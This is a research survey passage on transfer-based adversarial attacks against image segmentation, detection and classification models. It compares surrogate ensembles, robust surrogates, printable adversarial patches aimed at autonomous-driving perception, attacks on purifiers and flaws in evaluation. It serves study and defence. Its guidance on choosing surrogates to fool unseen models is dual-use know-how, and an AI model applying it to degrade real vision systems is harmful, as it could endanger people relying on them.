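Song and colleagues tested TranSegPGD, SegTrans, D-Scaling (presumably dynamic scaling) and EBAD, an attack on several surrogates from *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023). The table averages 12 transfer settings, all with a cap of 8/255. Song and colleagues didn't test FSPGD, and neither Park and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tested TranSegPGD.

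| Attack | What it chooses or weights | Drop in mIoU | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranSegPGD | Labelled pixels | 32.4 | 3.3 |
| D-Scaling | Nothing; it resizes the whole image | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Momentum | Nothing | 41.8 | 6.3 |
| EBAD | Surrogate models | 43.0 | 3.3 |
| SegTrans | Random regions to show the surrogate | 51.6 | 7.6 |

D-Scaling did better than TranSegPGD in 11 of 12 settings, with perturbations of about the same size. Three of its 12 scores are identical to those of another attack in the original table, which may be a copying error. Excluding those three settings would raise its advantage from 4.6 points to about six.

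SegTrans did better than every other attack in all 12 settings. Both it and TranSegPGD had a cap of 8, but SegTrans's typical change was close to that cap and more than twice TranSegPGD's. Since each mask exposes a small part of the image, plain sign steps of the usual size would probably leave many pixels well short of the cap. Larger steps or momentum may therefore account for some of SegTrans's advantage. Adding only the random masks to the momentum attack would test their effect better.

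### Attacks on several surrogates

EBAD's result suggests that using more surrogates can help more than weighting labelled pixels. But Song and colleagues list only one surrogate for each score, so it's unclear which other models EBAD used.

Cai and colleagues attacked up to six surrogate segmentation models at once and tested the perturbed images on PSPNet and DeepLabV3. The attack first balances the surrogates by dividing each model's loss by its initial value. It can then query the target, which means testing perturbed images on it. It raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, makes a new perturbation, tests it, and keeps the weight that works best. The results with queries don't measure transfer alone, because the attack uses the target's outputs to choose the perturbation.

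The table gives Cityscapes results averaged over the two target models with ResNet-101 backbones. All the surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones. The untargeted attack is meant to make as many labels wrong as possible, and the targeted attack is meant to change the largest class in the scene to a specific wrong class.

| Surrogates | Queries | mIoU after untargeted attack | Pixels given the chosen class (%) |
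|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.3 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.2 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.9 | 64.1 |

Without queries, doubling the number of surrogates nearly doubled the success of the targeted attack. Adding 20 queries helped much more, and two surrogates with queries did better than four without. The target's backbone also mattered. Without queries, the targeted attack with four surrogates succeeded on about half of the pixels when the target shared the surrogates' ResNet-50 backbone.

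It's harder to say how much the untargeted attack gains over a single surrogate. Cai and colleagues list mIoU scores of 24.18 and 25.74 for attacks from PSPNet-Res50 on the ResNet-101 targets, and lower scores for dynamic scaling. These scores exactly match the Cityscapes results from Gu and colleagues, whose targets scored about 63 on clean images, compared with 77 to 78 for the targets Cai and colleagues used. The baseline scores therefore seem to come from a different experiment with weaker models. The targeted test does include its own single-surrogate result, 8.9% on the ResNet-101 targets.

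Balancing the surrogates' losses made little difference for segmentation because they were already similar. It mattered much more for object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's, so it dominated the gradient when the two were weighted equally. On five unseen detectors, with perturbations capped at 10/255, balancing raised the average success rate of targeted attacks from 9.8% to 27.9% without any queries, and five queries raised it to 48.7%.

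### Perturbations confined to a patch

Unlike the attacks above, which change the whole image slightly, a patch attack can change a small block of pixels by any amount, so an attacker could print the patch and place it in a street. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, trained a separate patch on each of six CNNs and on SegFormer, a transformer. Each patch was 200 pixels wide and covered 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. For each model, they placed the same patch in the centre of every image. Their loss counts only labelled pixels that the surrogate still classifies correctly.

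The patches worked on the models they were trained on, even with new images. SegFormer's mIoU was 81.18 with a patch of random noise and 44.91 with the patch trained on it. For BiSeNetV2, the same comparison gave 68.44 and 29.91. But no patch lowered another model's mIoU by more than 0.23 points. Transfer was no better within the PIDNet family, which includes three CNNs of similar design but different sizes.

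These results show that a patch in a fixed position can fail completely on other models, but not that every patch would, since Shekhar and colleagues used only one surrogate at a time. They randomly scaled, cropped and flipped the images during training, which can reduce overfitting to the surrogate. But they added the patch after these transformations, so its size and orientation never changed. The position may also have been poor. They found that the CNN patches mostly affected nearby labels, so a patch in the middle of the road had little chance of disrupting the rest of the scene.

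Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, changed both the surrogates and the position. They trained one patch on SegFormer and PIDNet-S and placed it where SegFormer was least certain about a clean image. They measure uncertainty at each pixel by the normalised entropy of its class probabilities,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\log p_c,$$

which is 0 when the model is sure of one class and 1 when all $C$ classes are equally likely. Averaging this over Cityscapes made "pole" the most uncertain class. In each image, the method takes the area that SegFormer labels as pole, widens it slightly, and keeps the fifth of its pixels with the highest entropy. It then centres the patch on one of them at random.

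The training has two stages, adapted from TranSegPGD. The first uses SegFormer alone. The second adds PIDNet-S and gives more weight to the labelled pixels whose outputs have changed most. An extra term rewards patches for which the two surrogates' gradients point in similar directions. The first stage is meant to favour correctly classified pixels, but the published formula and setting give misclassified pixels more than twice as much weight.

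The table gives average mIoU on the four models not used in the training: two larger PIDNets and two versions of BiSeNet.

| Patch | mIoU on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 78.8 |
| OmniPatch in the centre | 74.6 |
| OmniPatch at random positions | 73.6 |
| OmniPatch where SegFormer is uncertain | 68.4 |

Even when placed in the centre of the image, OmniPatch transferred better than the patches from Shekhar and colleagues. Placing it where SegFormer was uncertain lowered mIoU by another 6.2 points, compared with 2.6 points from aligning the gradients. Poles are thin and probably hard for most models to segment, so the areas where SegFormer is uncertain may also be areas where other models are weak.

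However, a patch on a pole also hides part of the pole, and mIoU gives poles as much weight as roads. A noise patch in the same position would show how much of the damage comes from hiding objects. The noise scores from Aggarwal and colleagues are nearly identical to those from Shekhar and colleagues on four of the five CNNs, so Aggarwal and colleagues probably put their noise patch in the centre too. If so, the 6.2 points may overstate the benefit of finding places where the models are easy to fool.

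The result is also limited evidence about transfer to transformers, because SegFormer was a surrogate and all four unseen models were CNNs. The two PIDNets, which are related to the other surrogate, lost 12.3 and 14.7 points relative to noise, while the BiSeNets lost 6.5 and 8.1.

### Attacks made without a segmentation model

A segmentation model often uses a backbone designed for classification, so perturbations computed on a classifier might also degrade the segmentation model. Ming and colleagues tested this with TSAA and their own EGS-TSSA, whose generators change about half a percent of the pixels when there is no cap on the colour change. They trained the generators on ImageNet classifiers and tested them on three segmentation models and five object detectors. Average precision, the usual detection score, also runs from 0 to 100, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

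| Surrogate | Attack | Segmentation mIoU | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean images | 64.63 | 35.09 |
| Inception-v3 | TSAA | 37.90 | 23.56 |
| Inception-v3 | EGS-TSSA | 36.51 | 22.78 |
| ResNet-50 | TSAA | 53.03 | 23.29 |
| ResNet-50 | EGS-TSSA | 43.50 | 20.79 |

Restricting the perturbation to regions that matter to the classifier improved segmentation attacks by 9.5 points when the surrogate was ResNet-50, but by only 1.4 when it was Inception-v3. Switching surrogates changed the result by at least seven points for either attack. As with TSAA's high success on VGG-16, a comparison with random pixels of similar strength would show how much of the damage depends on the classifier.

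In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) used an autoencoder trained without labels as the surrogate, instead of a classifier. During training, their method perturbs each image to make reconstruction harder, then rotates it or shuffles its blocks, and the autoencoder learns to restore the original. Despite the method's name, the attack perturbs the whole image rather than selected pixels, to maximize the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

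With an autoencoder trained to undo rotations of paintings, Malik and colleagues' attack lowered the average precision of DETR, an object detector, from 39.7 to 11.9, compared with 17.2 for an earlier autoencoder attack. On a video segmentation task using the DINO model, it lowered the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 61.8 to 46.9, compared with 52.6 for the earlier attack. The perturbation could therefore degrade the results of models trained for different tasks on different images. But the attack could change pixels by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about three times the usual 8/255, so its scores aren't comparable with those for other segmentation attacks.

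Cai and colleagues found almost no transfer between detection and segmentation. Attacks computed on detectors rarely changed PSPNet's labels as intended, and attacks computed on segmentation models almost never fooled the detector RetinaNet. These attacks were targeted, so they had to produce a particular wrong answer. The attacks by Malik and by Ming only had to make the output worse, and damaging features that several tasks use may be enough to do that. When Cai and colleagues included both kinds of model among the surrogates and used queries to adjust the surrogates' weights, a single perturbation capped at 10/255 reached success rates of 60% to 70% on both tasks.

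## Which surrogate models share weak pixels with the target

In a sign step, the surrogate determines the direction in which each pixel's value changes. Replacing the surrogate can therefore change the whole perturbation, even if the attacker keeps the same rule for filtering, masking or weighting pixels. An attacker with access to several models must decide how many to use and how much they should differ in architecture and training.

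### Mixing CNNs and transformers

Chen and colleagues tested AdaEA, their attack with an agreement filter, on CIFAR-10 using eight mixes of surrogates and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows five of the mixes. Each cell gives the average success rate (%) on three targets, first for plain averaging and then for AdaEA.

| Surrogates | CNN targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 CNNs | 50.92 → 56.79 | 10.75 → 13.58 |
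| 3 CNNs, 1 transformer | 57.32 → 63.82 | 22.45 → 30.56 |
| 2 CNNs, 2 transformers | 31.63 → 42.87 | 24.39 → 50.96 |
| 1 CNN, 3 transformers | 43.76 → 49.66 | 54.49 → 72.83 |
| 3 transformers | 36.67 → 36.53 | 69.79 → 72.74 |

Adversarial examples crafted on three CNNs fooled CNN targets about half the time but hardly ever fooled transformers, and AdaEA made little difference. Examples crafted on three transformers worked on both kinds of target. Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers capture more general information because they model the whole image, but the CNN targets may simply have been easier to fool.

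Some of these averages are high because a surrogate was closely related to one of the targets. Adversarial examples made with the three CNNs, which included BiT-50, fooled BiT-101 68.2% of the time, and those made with the three transformers, which included Swin-T, fooled Swin-S 99.0% of the time. On the two CNN targets other than BiT-101, plain averaging succeeded 42.3% of the time with the three CNNs and 41.1% with the three transformers. The transformers were almost as good as the CNNs for attacking these two CNNs, even though one of the CNN surrogates, ResNet-18, belongs to the same family as one of them.

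Using more surrogates didn't always help. With plain averaging, two CNNs and two transformers did worse than three transformers against both CNN and transformer targets. Adding ResNet-18 to the three transformers lowered plain averaging's success rate against transformers by 15 points, probably because the CNN's gradient dominated. AdaEA avoided that loss, and the same addition raised its success rate against CNNs by 13 points.

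### A bound on transfer to unseen models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove an upper bound on how badly an adversarial example can do on unseen models. They treat the surrogates and the targets as samples from two distributions of models. In simplified notation, the bound is

$$R_T \le R_S + F + \frac{1}{c_1}D + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K.$$

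$R_T$ is the attack's expected failure on the targets, and $R_S$ is its average failure on the surrogates. The sharpness $F$ measures how much worse the attack on the surrogates could become if the image changed slightly. $D$ measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to images that already work on the surrogates (expected failure at most $r$). The last term shrinks as the number of surrogates $K$ grows. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between $D$ and $r$, and the bound holds with high probability over the choice of surrogates.

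In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest gap between an image's average failure on the surrogates and on the targets. Suppose one image fails on 10% of surrogates but 70% of targets. Then $D$ is at least 0.6. Adding more surrogates of the same kind reduces only the last term, but adding a different kind might reduce $D$.

Nobody can use the bound to predict a success rate, because computing $D$ requires access to the targets. The bound also assumes that the attacker draws surrogates independently. Zheng and colleagues got 200 surrogates by fine-tuning five models for 40 epochs each and saving a copy after every epoch, but copies from the same training run are unlikely to be independent.

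The DRAP attack uses one of these copies per step. It first finds a small change to the image that would weaken the attack on that copy, then computes the gradient at the changed image. This favours adversarial examples that still work after small changes. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, DRAP averaged a 46.2% success rate across 31 targets, compared with 31.6% for AdaEA using the five original models. But SIA, which transforms different parts of the image in different ways, reached 45.1% with those five models. DRAP beat SIA by about seven points on robust models, while SIA did better on ordinary ones.

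Zheng and colleagues then removed each type of surrogate in turn and measured success on targets of the same type.

| Surrogates removed | Success on that type (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNNs | 47.8 | −32.5 |
| Ordinary transformers | 35.2 | −7.4 |
| Robust CNNs | 23.7 | −1.2 |
| Robust transformers | 16.6 | −3.6 |

The drop for ordinary CNNs is large partly because two of the five original models were ordinary CNNs, while each other type had one. Removing only half of a type's copies made little difference, so a few surrogates of each type may be enough.

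Zheng and colleagues advise attackers to mix ordinary and robust surrogates before mixing CNNs and transformers, because removing ordinary models of one architecture usually reduced transfer to ordinary models of the other but had little effect on robust targets. Likewise, removing robust models of one architecture usually reduced transfer to robust models of the other but had little effect on ordinary targets. This evidence is indirect because each test removed only one type of model, such as robust CNNs. Removing robust CNNs and robust transformers together would better test how much attacks on robust targets depend on robust surrogates.

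### Many surrogates, a few at a time

Using 20 surrogates at every step takes about five times as much computation as using four. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, reduce the computation by choosing a few at random for each step. Their selective ensemble attack (SEA) drew from 20 ordinary CNNs. They combined it with momentum and tested it on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives success rates in percent against two target CNNs, two transformers and four defences.

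| Surrogates at each step | ViT | Swin | All eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four | 54.7 | 52.0 | 72.6 |
| Four chosen at random from 20 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| All 20 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 93.2 |

If the attack chooses models independently at each step, it will use about 18 of the 20 over ten steps. AdaEA, with four fixed surrogates, reached 73.8% and took 15 times as long as SEA. A wider range of models therefore helped much more than a better rule for combining the same four. But the gain was smaller with stronger base attacks. When the base attack varied the image's frequency content, random selection raised average success only from 92.6% to 95.9%.

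These results also qualify AdaEA's table, because an attack built only on CNN surrogates still fooled both transformers more than three-quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues used twice AdaEA's perturbation limit, a different dataset, and momentum, so the number of surrogates can't explain the whole difference. But within their test, increasing the surrogates from four CNNs to 20 raised success on the transformers by more than 30 percentage points.

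Using every model seems to matter more than choosing the best ones. When each of the 20 surrogates was used in only one step, with two per step, success averaged 85.5%. Allowing repeats lowered the average to 83.5%, and a method that learned which models to select reached 83.0%.

Yang and colleagues also compared sets of four surrogates from one family with a mixed set of one surrogate from each of four families. The four VGGs averaged 65.6%, the four DenseNets 76.5% and the mixed set 78.5%. The mixed set beat the best single family by only two points, but it beat the average family by about six, which is the fairer comparison for an attacker who doesn't know which family will work best.

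### Robust models as surrogates

A surrogate's training can affect transfer as much as its architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, whose sensitivity maps mark a model's important pixels, ran plain PGD on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary models 6.2% of the time on average, while those computed on a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary models 78.5% of the time.

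The second average includes an ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. Without it, the average is 72.8%. Both averages include ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, and on those two models the success rates were 5.9% and 69.7%. Robust training may not explain the whole gap, since the two surrogates also have different architectures. Testing an ordinary Swin-B surrogate at the same limit would help separate the two effects.

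Wang, Zheng and colleagues don't treat the 78.5% as proof that the models share weaknesses, because a perturbation this large can damage the image enough to confuse many models. When perturbations were limited to 4/255, those from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and those from the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Models with the same architecture therefore don't necessarily share weak pixels.

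Transfer between robust models was also low at this limit, averaging 5.8% across 12 pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this is more significant than it looks, because even direct attacks on these models succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives an average of about 18% for the robust pairs, compared with about 3% for transfer from the ordinary ResNet-50 to other ordinary models. This ratio may be a better measure of how similar the models are, but attackers care about the actual success rates, which differ by only three points (5.8% and 2.8%).

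They also found that plain PGD transferred between robust models as well as OPS, the strongest transfer attack in their tests. They take this to mean that shared sensitivity, rather than a clever attack, causes the transfer. But at the larger perturbation limit of 16/255, OPS averaged 48.5% and PGD 37.2%, so the design of the attack still matters there.

The pattern was stronger in systems that answer questions about images. The systems used the same language model but different image encoders, either ordinary CLIP or one of three robust encoders. At 4/255, attacks computed with CLIP changed the robust systems' answers at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks computed with one robust encoder, FARE, succeeded 11.6% of the time on another, SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. All three robust encoders started as CLIP and were then adversarially trained. Their shared starting point may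 have helped attacks transfer between them, but it didn't help attacks from CLIP.

*Defense That Attacks* also tested robust models as surrogates, but on a larger scale, training robust versions of 36 architectures. It attacked four small models, each in ordinary and robust form, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on eight larger models. The attacks used momentum and integrated gradients, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

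| Surrogates | Robust targets (%) | Ordinary targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Robust surrogates did better on both kinds of target, by 35 points on robust targets but only six on ordinary ones. The test included images that the targets would have misclassified without an attack. Across the whole collection, robust models correctly classified only 50% to 72% of clean images, so a score of 48.09% may represent only a modest drop. The robust training also used perturbations of 2/255, and an attack eight times as large may fool these models whether or not they share weaknesses with the surrogate.

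Both studies suggest that ordinary surrogates are a poor choice against robust targets. The evidence for using robust surrogates against ordinary targets is weaker when perturbations are small. In the GreedyPixel experiment, which also used a limit of 4/255, ranking pixels with robust models worked only slightly better than a random order against an ordinary ResNet-50.

An attacker who switches to a robust surrogate may also need to change the attack. In Jiang and Chen's tests, random resizing helped with an ordinary surrogate but hurt with two robust ones. Attacks may therefore rank differently with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones.

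### Does a good surrogate have few sensitive pixels?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose that a good surrogate should have a compact set of sensitive pixels. An attack on a surrogate with many sensitive pixels may waste changes on pixels that the target ignores. They use this to explain why perturbations transferred better from the robust ResNet-50 to the ordinary one than in the other direction. The robust model is harder to fool with any attack, but the difference remains after dividing the transfer rates by the white-box rates, which gives 5.6% from robust to ordinary and about 1.2% from ordinary to robust.

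However, the linear approximation predicts the opposite. Suppose model A is sensitive to 20 pixels and model B to the same 20 plus 80 others. Their gradients have the same sign at the shared pixels, and each sensitive pixel can add 1 to the loss. A sign step computed on B moves all 20 shared pixels in the direction that raises A's loss, so it adds 20, as much as a direct attack would. A step computed on A also moves the other 80 pixels, but in directions unrelated to B's gradient, so it raises B's loss by only about 20 out of a possible 100. The model with more sensitive pixels is the better surrogate here because the budget limits each pixel separately, so moving extra pixels doesn't reduce how far the shared ones can move.

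If the criterion works, this example leaves out the reason. The broader model's gradient may be noisier and give the wrong direction at some of the shared pixels. Or an iterated attack may fool the broader model mainly through pixels that the other model ignores, and make little progress on the rest. Counting sensitive pixels doesn't test either explanation. A more useful measure would be how often the surrogate's directions at its sensitive pixels match those of several other models.

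### One attack against many purifiers

The best evidence for the criterion comes from attacks on image purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations through DDIM, a diffusion purifier that they limited to three denoising steps, and averaged the loss over five random runs at each step. They tested the perturbations, which were limited to 4/255, on eight other purifiers and on the unprotected classifier. The average success rate was 80.4% across all nine targets. On the eight purifiers alone it was 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for ordinary PGD, which ignores the purifier.

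The choice of surrogate purifier made a large difference, as these success rates show.

| Target | DDIM (%) | Mean filter (%) | Gaussian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 82.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| DiffPure | 63.6 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 58.0 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| SSNI | 91.2 | 13.2 | 16.2 |

The two simple filters leave more pixels sensitive than DDIM does, so the results fit the criterion. But a simpler explanation is that a perturbation that survives a strong purifier will probably survive a weaker one, whether or not the two leave the same pixels exposed. Averaging over random runs also raised success considerably. On DiffPure, using five runs instead of one raised it from 49.0% to 63.6%, while using three denoising steps instead of one raised it from 57.6% to 63.6%.

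Every test used the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker already knew half of each target system. Wang, Zheng and colleagues note that this didn't make transfer inevitable, since attacks made with the simple filters used the same classifier and transferred poorly to the strongest purifiers. Even so, the 80.4% shows transfer between purifiers, not to an entirely unknown system, and it could be much lower with a different classifier behind each purifier.

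### Giving models different weaknesses

Defenders can try to minimize the weak pixels their models share with the models an attacker might use. One method is to train models to have dissimilar gradients, which reduced transfer in both *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* and *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*.

*TRS* (2021), which proposes a later way to train such ensembles, shows that low gradient similarity alone doesn't ensure low transfer. The models also have to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the image changes. Otherwise, gradients that are perpendicular at the original image may become aligned as the attack changes the image. Ordinarily trained ImageNet models also have gradients with cosine similarities close to zero, yet strong attacks transfer between them.

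A defender who picks one of several models at random for each image gains little protection if the models share weaknesses. The DDIM attack would still succeed 79.5% of the time against a system that picked one of the eight purifiers at random.

Separate weaknesses don't guarantee protection either. The ordinary and robust ResNet-50s share almost no weaknesses at 4/255, and an attack computed on the ordinary model fools it every time but fools the robust one only 0.4% of the time. If the system chose between them at random, that attack would succeed on 50.2% of images. A direct attack on the robust model succeeds only 32.2% of the time, so the defender would do better to use that model alone. Each model in such a system needs to be robust by itself as well as different from the others.

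Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest training robust models to rely on different features or to have less similar sensitivity maps, but they don't test either idea. Either defence would also have to withstand attackers who use many surrogates. If each deployed model resembles a different public model, an attack like SEA can use all of those public models as surrogates, although one perturbation that works on every model may be hard to find.

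Another defence varies how far each pixel may move during adversarial training, which ordinarily gives every pixel the same limit. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) uses a heat map to find the regions that matter most to the model, keeps the full limit there and lowers it elsewhere. Unlike a positive weight on the gradient, the lower limit affects a sign step because it changes how far each pixel can move. On CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, the method improved accuracy on clean images without reducing robustness.

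Its main tests attack the trained model directly, so they don't show whether the method makes transfer harder. It might make transfer easier between models trained this way. The method encourages a model to focus on the most important regions, and *Defense That Attacks* attributes transfer between robust models to their focus on the same meaningful parts of the image. An experiment could test this by training several models with reweighted pixels and several with a uniform limit, then comparing how well attacks transfer within each group.

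## How to tell whether pixel choice caused the transfer

Switching surrogates can change transfer by tens of percentage points while the rule for choosing pixels stays the same. When researchers add such a rule to an attack and success rises, they therefore have to check what else changed. The conclusion that the rule found better pixels depends on six premises:

1. The targets classified the images correctly before the attack.
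2. They failed because of the perturbation's direction, not because the image was badly damaged in general.
3. The attacks with and without the rule changed the images by the same amount.
4. Both attacks had the same models, computing time and tuning.
5. The rule helped through the locations it chose, not through a side effect such as more varied gradients.
6. The gain would also appear with other surrogates and targets.

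### Errors that existed before the attack

Suppose a target misclassifies a share $e$ of the clean images, and an attack fools it on a share $r$ of the rest. If the old errors remain, the error rate on all the perturbed images is

$$R = e + (1-e)\,r.$$

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues reports $R$. Its adversarially trained target has an error rate of 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% with momentum, and the lowest rate under any untargeted attack is 38.4%. The model probably misclassifies about that share of images without an attack. If $e$ is 38%, the momentum attack fools the model on only about 4% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

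These errors raise the score equally with and without a pixel rule, so they can't create a gain for the rule. They make a real gain look smaller, so a ten-point gain on the remaining images would appear as 6.2 points. Counting only images that fooled the surrogate is riskier, because the attacks with and without the rule may then be judged on different images.

Testing on a common set of images that every model classifies correctly before the attack avoids both problems. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used 500 such images, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) used 5,000 in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. However, these images are probably easier than average, and each added model can shrink the set.

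### General damage to the image

Wang, Zheng and colleagues lowered the cap from 16/255 to 4/255 to limit success that comes from general damage rather than shared weak pixels. In a separate test, they kept the larger cap but required the attack to produce a particular wrong label. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary models.

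| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen wrong label, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

Lowering the perturbation cap from 16/255 to 4/255 cut the transfer success rate of the best attack, OPS, from 71.9% to 14.3%, although OPS still fooled the surrogate 96.4% of the time. BFA transferred better than MEF at 16/255 but worse at 4/255.

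But a smaller cap weakens well-aimed perturbations too. In the linear approximation, cutting the cap to a quarter also cuts the loss increase to a quarter, and the success rate can fall by a larger factor if few images lie close to a decision boundary. So we can't infer from the drop how much of the 71.9% came from general damage, only that a gain at 16/255 may not carry over to perturbations that are harder to see.

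Requiring a chosen label is a more specific test, because general damage rarely produces one particular label out of a thousand. But these targeted rates may be too low, since the listed settings allow only ten steps. AWT produced the chosen label on its own surrogate only 13.6% of the time, so it scored 0.0% on the target models partly because the attack was unfinished. Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps with the same cap. In their benchmark, L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply, reached 41.5% on ViT and 84.3% on Swin.

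A direct control would keep the perturbation's size but remove its fit to the image, for example by adding the perturbation computed for a different image. Suppose a pixel rule raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, and the success rate of the swapped perturbations rises from 15% to 25%. General damage to the image could then explain the whole gain. This control is somewhat too strict, because some perturbations fool models on many images, and the control would count their effect as general damage.

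### Equal caps and unequal budgets

Two attacks with the same cap can change an image by very different amounts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 attacks under the same cap and found that almost all of them altered images more noticeably than PGD on five measures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, reports the perturbation's length and two measures of image quality alongside success. Reporting these measures adds little work because they don't depend on the target, and researchers need to compute them only once per attack.

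This check matters more when an attack uses a rule to choose pixels. An agreement filter usually reduces the total change, so even if it chooses better pixels, its examples could transfer less often than those from an attack that changes every pixel. An attack whose density is limited only on average can instead have an unfair advantage. Plotting success against the actual size of the change would make both comparisons fairer.

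The target may also receive a different image from the one the attacker made. The standard pipeline for a ResNet-50 enlarges the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, which discards 23% of the area. Li and colleagues found that applying each target's own preprocessing raised average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%. The effect was small for an attack on the whole image, but a sparse attack could be weakened much more if many of its pixels were near the edge.

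Saving the image can also remove changes. Wang and colleagues recommend storing adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because many studies test unrounded values that such files can't store. The staircase attack weights its steps, making them smaller where gradients are small. With ten steps of 1.6/255 and the lowest weight of 1/64, a pixel value moves by at most a quarter of one brightness level, so rounding removes the change if the original value was a whole number.

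### Extra models, time and tuning

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks that don't use the target's internals and tested several common ways of comparing them. One pitfall was comparing a new attack with a baseline that had fewer resources. ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models to guide its queries to the target, needed 1,242 queries on average, while the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then used the same four models to try a transfer attack first, and ran the Square Attack only on the images where the transfer failed. This cut the average to 117. The baseline for the learned patch masks had a similar disadvantage because it used fewer models.

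Attacks that take the same number of steps can also differ in running time. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, SMI-FGSM looked slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same running time. With enough steps, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%.

Suya and colleagues also warn against stopping an attack once it fools the surrogate, because success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still rising. The surrogate's loss wasn't a reliable signal either, since it kept rising after success against a robust Inception-v3 had peaked at about ten steps. A pixel rule could therefore appear to help only because it slows the attack down or speeds it up. Plotting success after every step, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, would reveal this.

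Their other main criticism was that many tests were too easy. With a large enough budget, almost every attack had a success rate close to 100% on ordinary models, so the attacks were hard to tell apart. On a robust target, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

Later evaluations have fixed some of these problems. Zhao and colleagues gave similar attacks the same number of altered image copies per step and found that random resizing, one of the earliest, beat all its successors in the comparison. Li and colleagues ran every attack for 100 steps, used ten surrogates in turn, and searched for the best combination of existing techniques. The best one used random noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, resizing, shifting and a form of momentum, and it reduced the targets' average accuracy to 42.42%. Adding brightness scaling weakened the attack slightly, raising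 accuracy to 43.12%, and mixing in other images as well raised it to 44.11%. A pixel rule that improves a plain momentum attack might likewise add nothing to a strong one.

Tests that were already easy have become easier. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, OPS now fools ViT on 90.6% of images using a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Comparisons at equal steps are still more common than comparisons at equal running time, and the 2026 benchmark also fixes the number of steps.

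### What the 2026 benchmark standardises

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 images. They capped perturbations at 16/255 and ran untargeted attacks for ten steps. The 13 test models are four CNNs, four transformers and five defences. Most attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and attacks that don't change the optimiser build on the momentum attack. The table lists the best untargeted attack in each category, with success rates in percent.

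| What the attack changes | Best attack | All 13 models | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient calculation | MEF | 77.5 | 68.4 |
| Input image | OPS | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| Loss function | BFA | 71.6 | 52.7 |
| Trains a generator | LTP | 75.1 | 53.5 |
| Surrogate model | DRA | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| Uses several surrogates | MBA | 74.1 | 53.7 |

For comparison, the momentum attack averages 38.3% and fools ViT 14.5% of the time. All these averages include success on the surrogates themselves.

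The benchmark makes it easy to spot attacks that only looked good against weak baselines. VMI-FGSM, an early attack that corrects the gradient using nearby images, averages 52.7%, while two later attacks in the same category, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 36.3% and 39.9%.

It is less useful for finding out why an attack works. The standard settings don't equalise the number of gradients per step or the work needed to prepare a model, and DRA fine-tunes its surrogate before the attack begins. Wang and colleagues advise reporting how much computation each attack uses and comparing attacks within a category, because methods from different categories can be combined. They point out that newer published weights for ResNets are more robust than older ones, so two studies that report using ResNet-50 may have used quite different models.

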